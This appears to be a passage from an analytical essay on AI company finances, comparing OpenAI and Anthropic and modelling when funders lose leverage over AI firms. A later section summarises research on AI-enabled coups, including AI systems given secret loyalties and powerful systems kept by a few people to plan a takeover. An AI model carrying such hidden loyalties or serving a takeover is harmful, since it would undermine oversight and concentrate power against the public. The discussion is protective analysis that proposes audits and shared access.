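Revenue is the other way to reduce the need for outside money. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so much of the cost of their clusters appears in their operating expenses. In the table comparing the two companies, OpenAI's figures come mostly from press reports citing unnamed sources, and Anthropic's from its filings.

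| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Expenses per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |
| Spending commitments | About $750 billion through 2030 | $895 billion |

Anthropic was close to paying for its current operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It then slipped back into a loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing bought at short notice. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, reported that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion that quarter.

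Anthropic may still need outside money to expand. If it paid its $895 billion of commitments evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, a third more than its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentioned another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. Another quarter of 47% growth would lift revenue above $90 billion a year, but growth had already slowed to that rate in the third quarter from 144% in the second. Anthropic must also pay its staff and other bills.

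Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in outside money from its November public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

OpenAI is much further from covering its own costs. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). In July it told investors to expect a total shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If that total still holds, the shortfall will average about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, so OpenAI does not seem to expect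 to fund itself this decade.

Even those forecasts assume that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. Radar Digital estimated OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged since September. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in reserve, enough to last about two and a half years if it uses cash at the rate forecast for 2027. Its funders therefore can't force it to change course within weeks, as WeWork's funders did.

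Computing may also become cheaper to rent. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in early December. Lower rents would help Anthropic and OpenAI cover their own costs but reduce the income of SpaceX, which rents out clusters.

### A simple model of when the need ends

A company's yearly need for outside money is:

Need = capital spending + running costs − revenue

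Running costs here include staff and electricity but not chips, which capital spending already covers. A company without savings must raise this amount from investors or lenders. If the amount is negative, the company has money to spare.

Suppose Harbour buys a one-gigawatt cluster for $38 billion in 2027. That year it also has $12 billion of running costs and $20 billion of revenue, so it needs $30 billion of outside money. Its total spending then grows by 40% a year. The table shows the results if its revenue doubles every year or grows by 70% a year.

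| Billions of dollars | Spending | Revenue if it doubles | Need | Revenue if it grows 70% | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2028 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| 2029 | 98 | 80 | 18 | 58 | 40 |
| 2030 | 137 | 160 | −23 | 98 | 39 |
| 2031 | 192 | – | – | 167 | 25 |
| 2032 | 269 | – | – | 284 | −15 |

Harbour stops needing outside money in 2030 if revenue doubles each year, after raising $78 billion. With the slower growth, it needs outside money until 2032 and has to raise $170 billion. If it borrowed all of that at 8%, it would pay nearly $14 billion a year in interest, almost all of its 2032 surplus, and would still owe the $170 billion.

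The number of years until revenue catches up with spending is:

t = ln(S / R) / ln((1 + r) / (1 + g))

*S* and *R* are spending and revenue in the first year, *g* is the yearly growth of spending, and *r* is the yearly growth of revenue. The formula gives 2.6 years if revenue doubles each year and 4.7 if it grows by 70%. It has no useful answer when spending grows as fast as revenue. If Harbour's revenue grew by 70% a year and competition forced its spending to grow at the same rate, its need for outside money would also grow by 70% a year and never end.

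Harbour could also stop needing outside money immediately by not building the $38 billion cluster, which would leave it with $8 billion to spare in 2027. It would soon lose revenue as rivals released better models, but an owner who thought the existing cluster was enough for some purpose might accept that.

### Does funders' power end when it would matter most?

Harbour's funders have the most power in 2027, when its models still earn too little to pay for the next cluster. By 2030 or 2032, the models earn hundreds of billions of dollars, probably because they can do far more. They could also do far more harm, but Harbour would no longer need outside money. If this pattern is typical, funders can restrain an AI company while its models are relatively weak, but not once they are dangerous.

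In 2027, funders who expected this could ask for permanent rights, such as a veto over releasing models that fail a safety test. But the funders of Elon Musk's companies are not known to have asked for anything like that.

One reply is that companies take on debts that last beyond the year they become profitable. Anthropic is an example. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if needed.

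Anthropic will therefore owe rent into the early 2030s even if it never raises money again. The equipment is also in buildings owned by other companies, so a creditor could take it over more easily than the chips in Memphis. But a creditor can do this only after a default, so long debts are least useful against a very profitable company, the kind the timing argument is about.

Chip suppliers can constrain an AI company's owner for longer than lenders can. A company with plenty of cash no longer needs to borrow, but it still needs Nvidia or another supplier whenever it expands or replaces old equipment. This dependence can last as long as the company wants to stay at the frontier. However, suppliers can only delay the next cluster. If a few months with a very capable model were enough to cause a catastrophe, the owner could cause one without buying more chips.

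Rivals' spending could also keep AI companies dependent on outside money. Meta and Alphabet paid for everything from their own earnings until the race to build data centers. Anthropic's operating profit lasted one quarter. As long as several companies compete closely, each has a strong reason to spend its profits and then raise more from outside.

Rivalry makes it likely that most AI companies will need outside money for several more years. But a company that got far ahead could slow its spending without losing customers, and become independent while its rivals still needed funders. Rivalry therefore provides little protection against a single owner in the situation where that owner's decisions would matter most.

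### When an owner no longer needs other people

An owner needs more than money from other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), are more concerned about labor. They argue that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove that restraint, so a small group or even one person could seize power.

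They describe three ways this could happen. The head of an AI company or a government could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that armies or governments later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computers.

Their argument resembles the timing argument, but the need for workers and the need for money may end at different times. An AI company that replaces its researchers with AI still needs chips and electricity, probably more than before, so its owner could stop depending on staff while still depending on funders and suppliers. At OpenAI in 2023, employees' threats to leave helped decide who ran the company. An owner whose AI did most of the research could ignore such threats, which would make dependence on funders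 a more important check. Funders would be a poor substitute, though, because they mostly want their money back, whereas employees may refuse to help with something they think is wrong.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits to find secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to powerful systems instead of one. Funders could require any of these in a contract while a company still needs their money. An outside auditor with continuing access would be more useful than a promise, because without one the funders might not know if the company broke its promise.

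Other writers expect people to lose influence without a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil does not need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to invest in people or listen to them. They fear that AI will reduce governments' and companies' need for people in the same way. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need people to work and take part in them, and that this incentive could gradually weaken as AI takes over those roles.

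The evidence for the comparison with oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. This gives some hope that strong rules could also hold for AI companies, if people establish them before the companies become financially independent.

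### What a funding drought might do

If investors lost interest in AI, it could end up in fewer hands, even though companies would also build fewer clusters, which someone worried about powerful AI might welcome. In October 2026, Musk predicted that many firms that rent out AI computing, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, would fail or merge, though Stanciuc noted that Musk gave no date. The same reasoning could apply to the companies that develop AI.

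Suppose ten companies each own a tenth of the world's AI computing, and lenders and investors stop providing money. Seven go bankrupt, and the other three, which have profitable older businesses, buy the bankrupt companies' chips at low prices. Nobody builds a new cluster for two years, so the loss of funding does restrain spending. But it also leaves each surviving owner with a third of the computing instead of a tenth, and these owners need outside money less than the failed companies did.

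OpenAI would be more exposed to a shortage of outside money than Microsoft or Google. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still struggled to find enough investors, according to Radar Digital. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. SpaceX has Starlink and an investment-grade rating, but it still relies on outside money, so a shortage would force Musk to build more slowly too, while Microsoft could continue with little change.

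It is doubtful whether a funding drought has begun. When The Information introduced a panel of executives from three firms that rent out computing, it described capital, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck. Those firms borrow heavily, so a shortage of money affects them first. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for clusters that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Credit tightened in the autumn, but less than a month after Musk's prediction Anthropic held the largest public offering ever. Dina reported that an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI said their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Investors seemed to be still funding AI companies but choosing among them more carefully.

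A real funding shortage might also make the remaining funders more powerful. After a financial panic in 1893 bankrupted many American railroads, the banker J. P. Morgan reorganized several of them and often put their shares in trusts whose members he helped choose. Like WeWork when SoftBank rescued it, the railroads had few other sources of money. An AI company in that position might have to accept conditions that Musk could refuse in 2026, and a funder who cared about safety could use this to demand safety conditions. But the funder would then have a great deal of control over frontier AI, perhaps over several companies at once.
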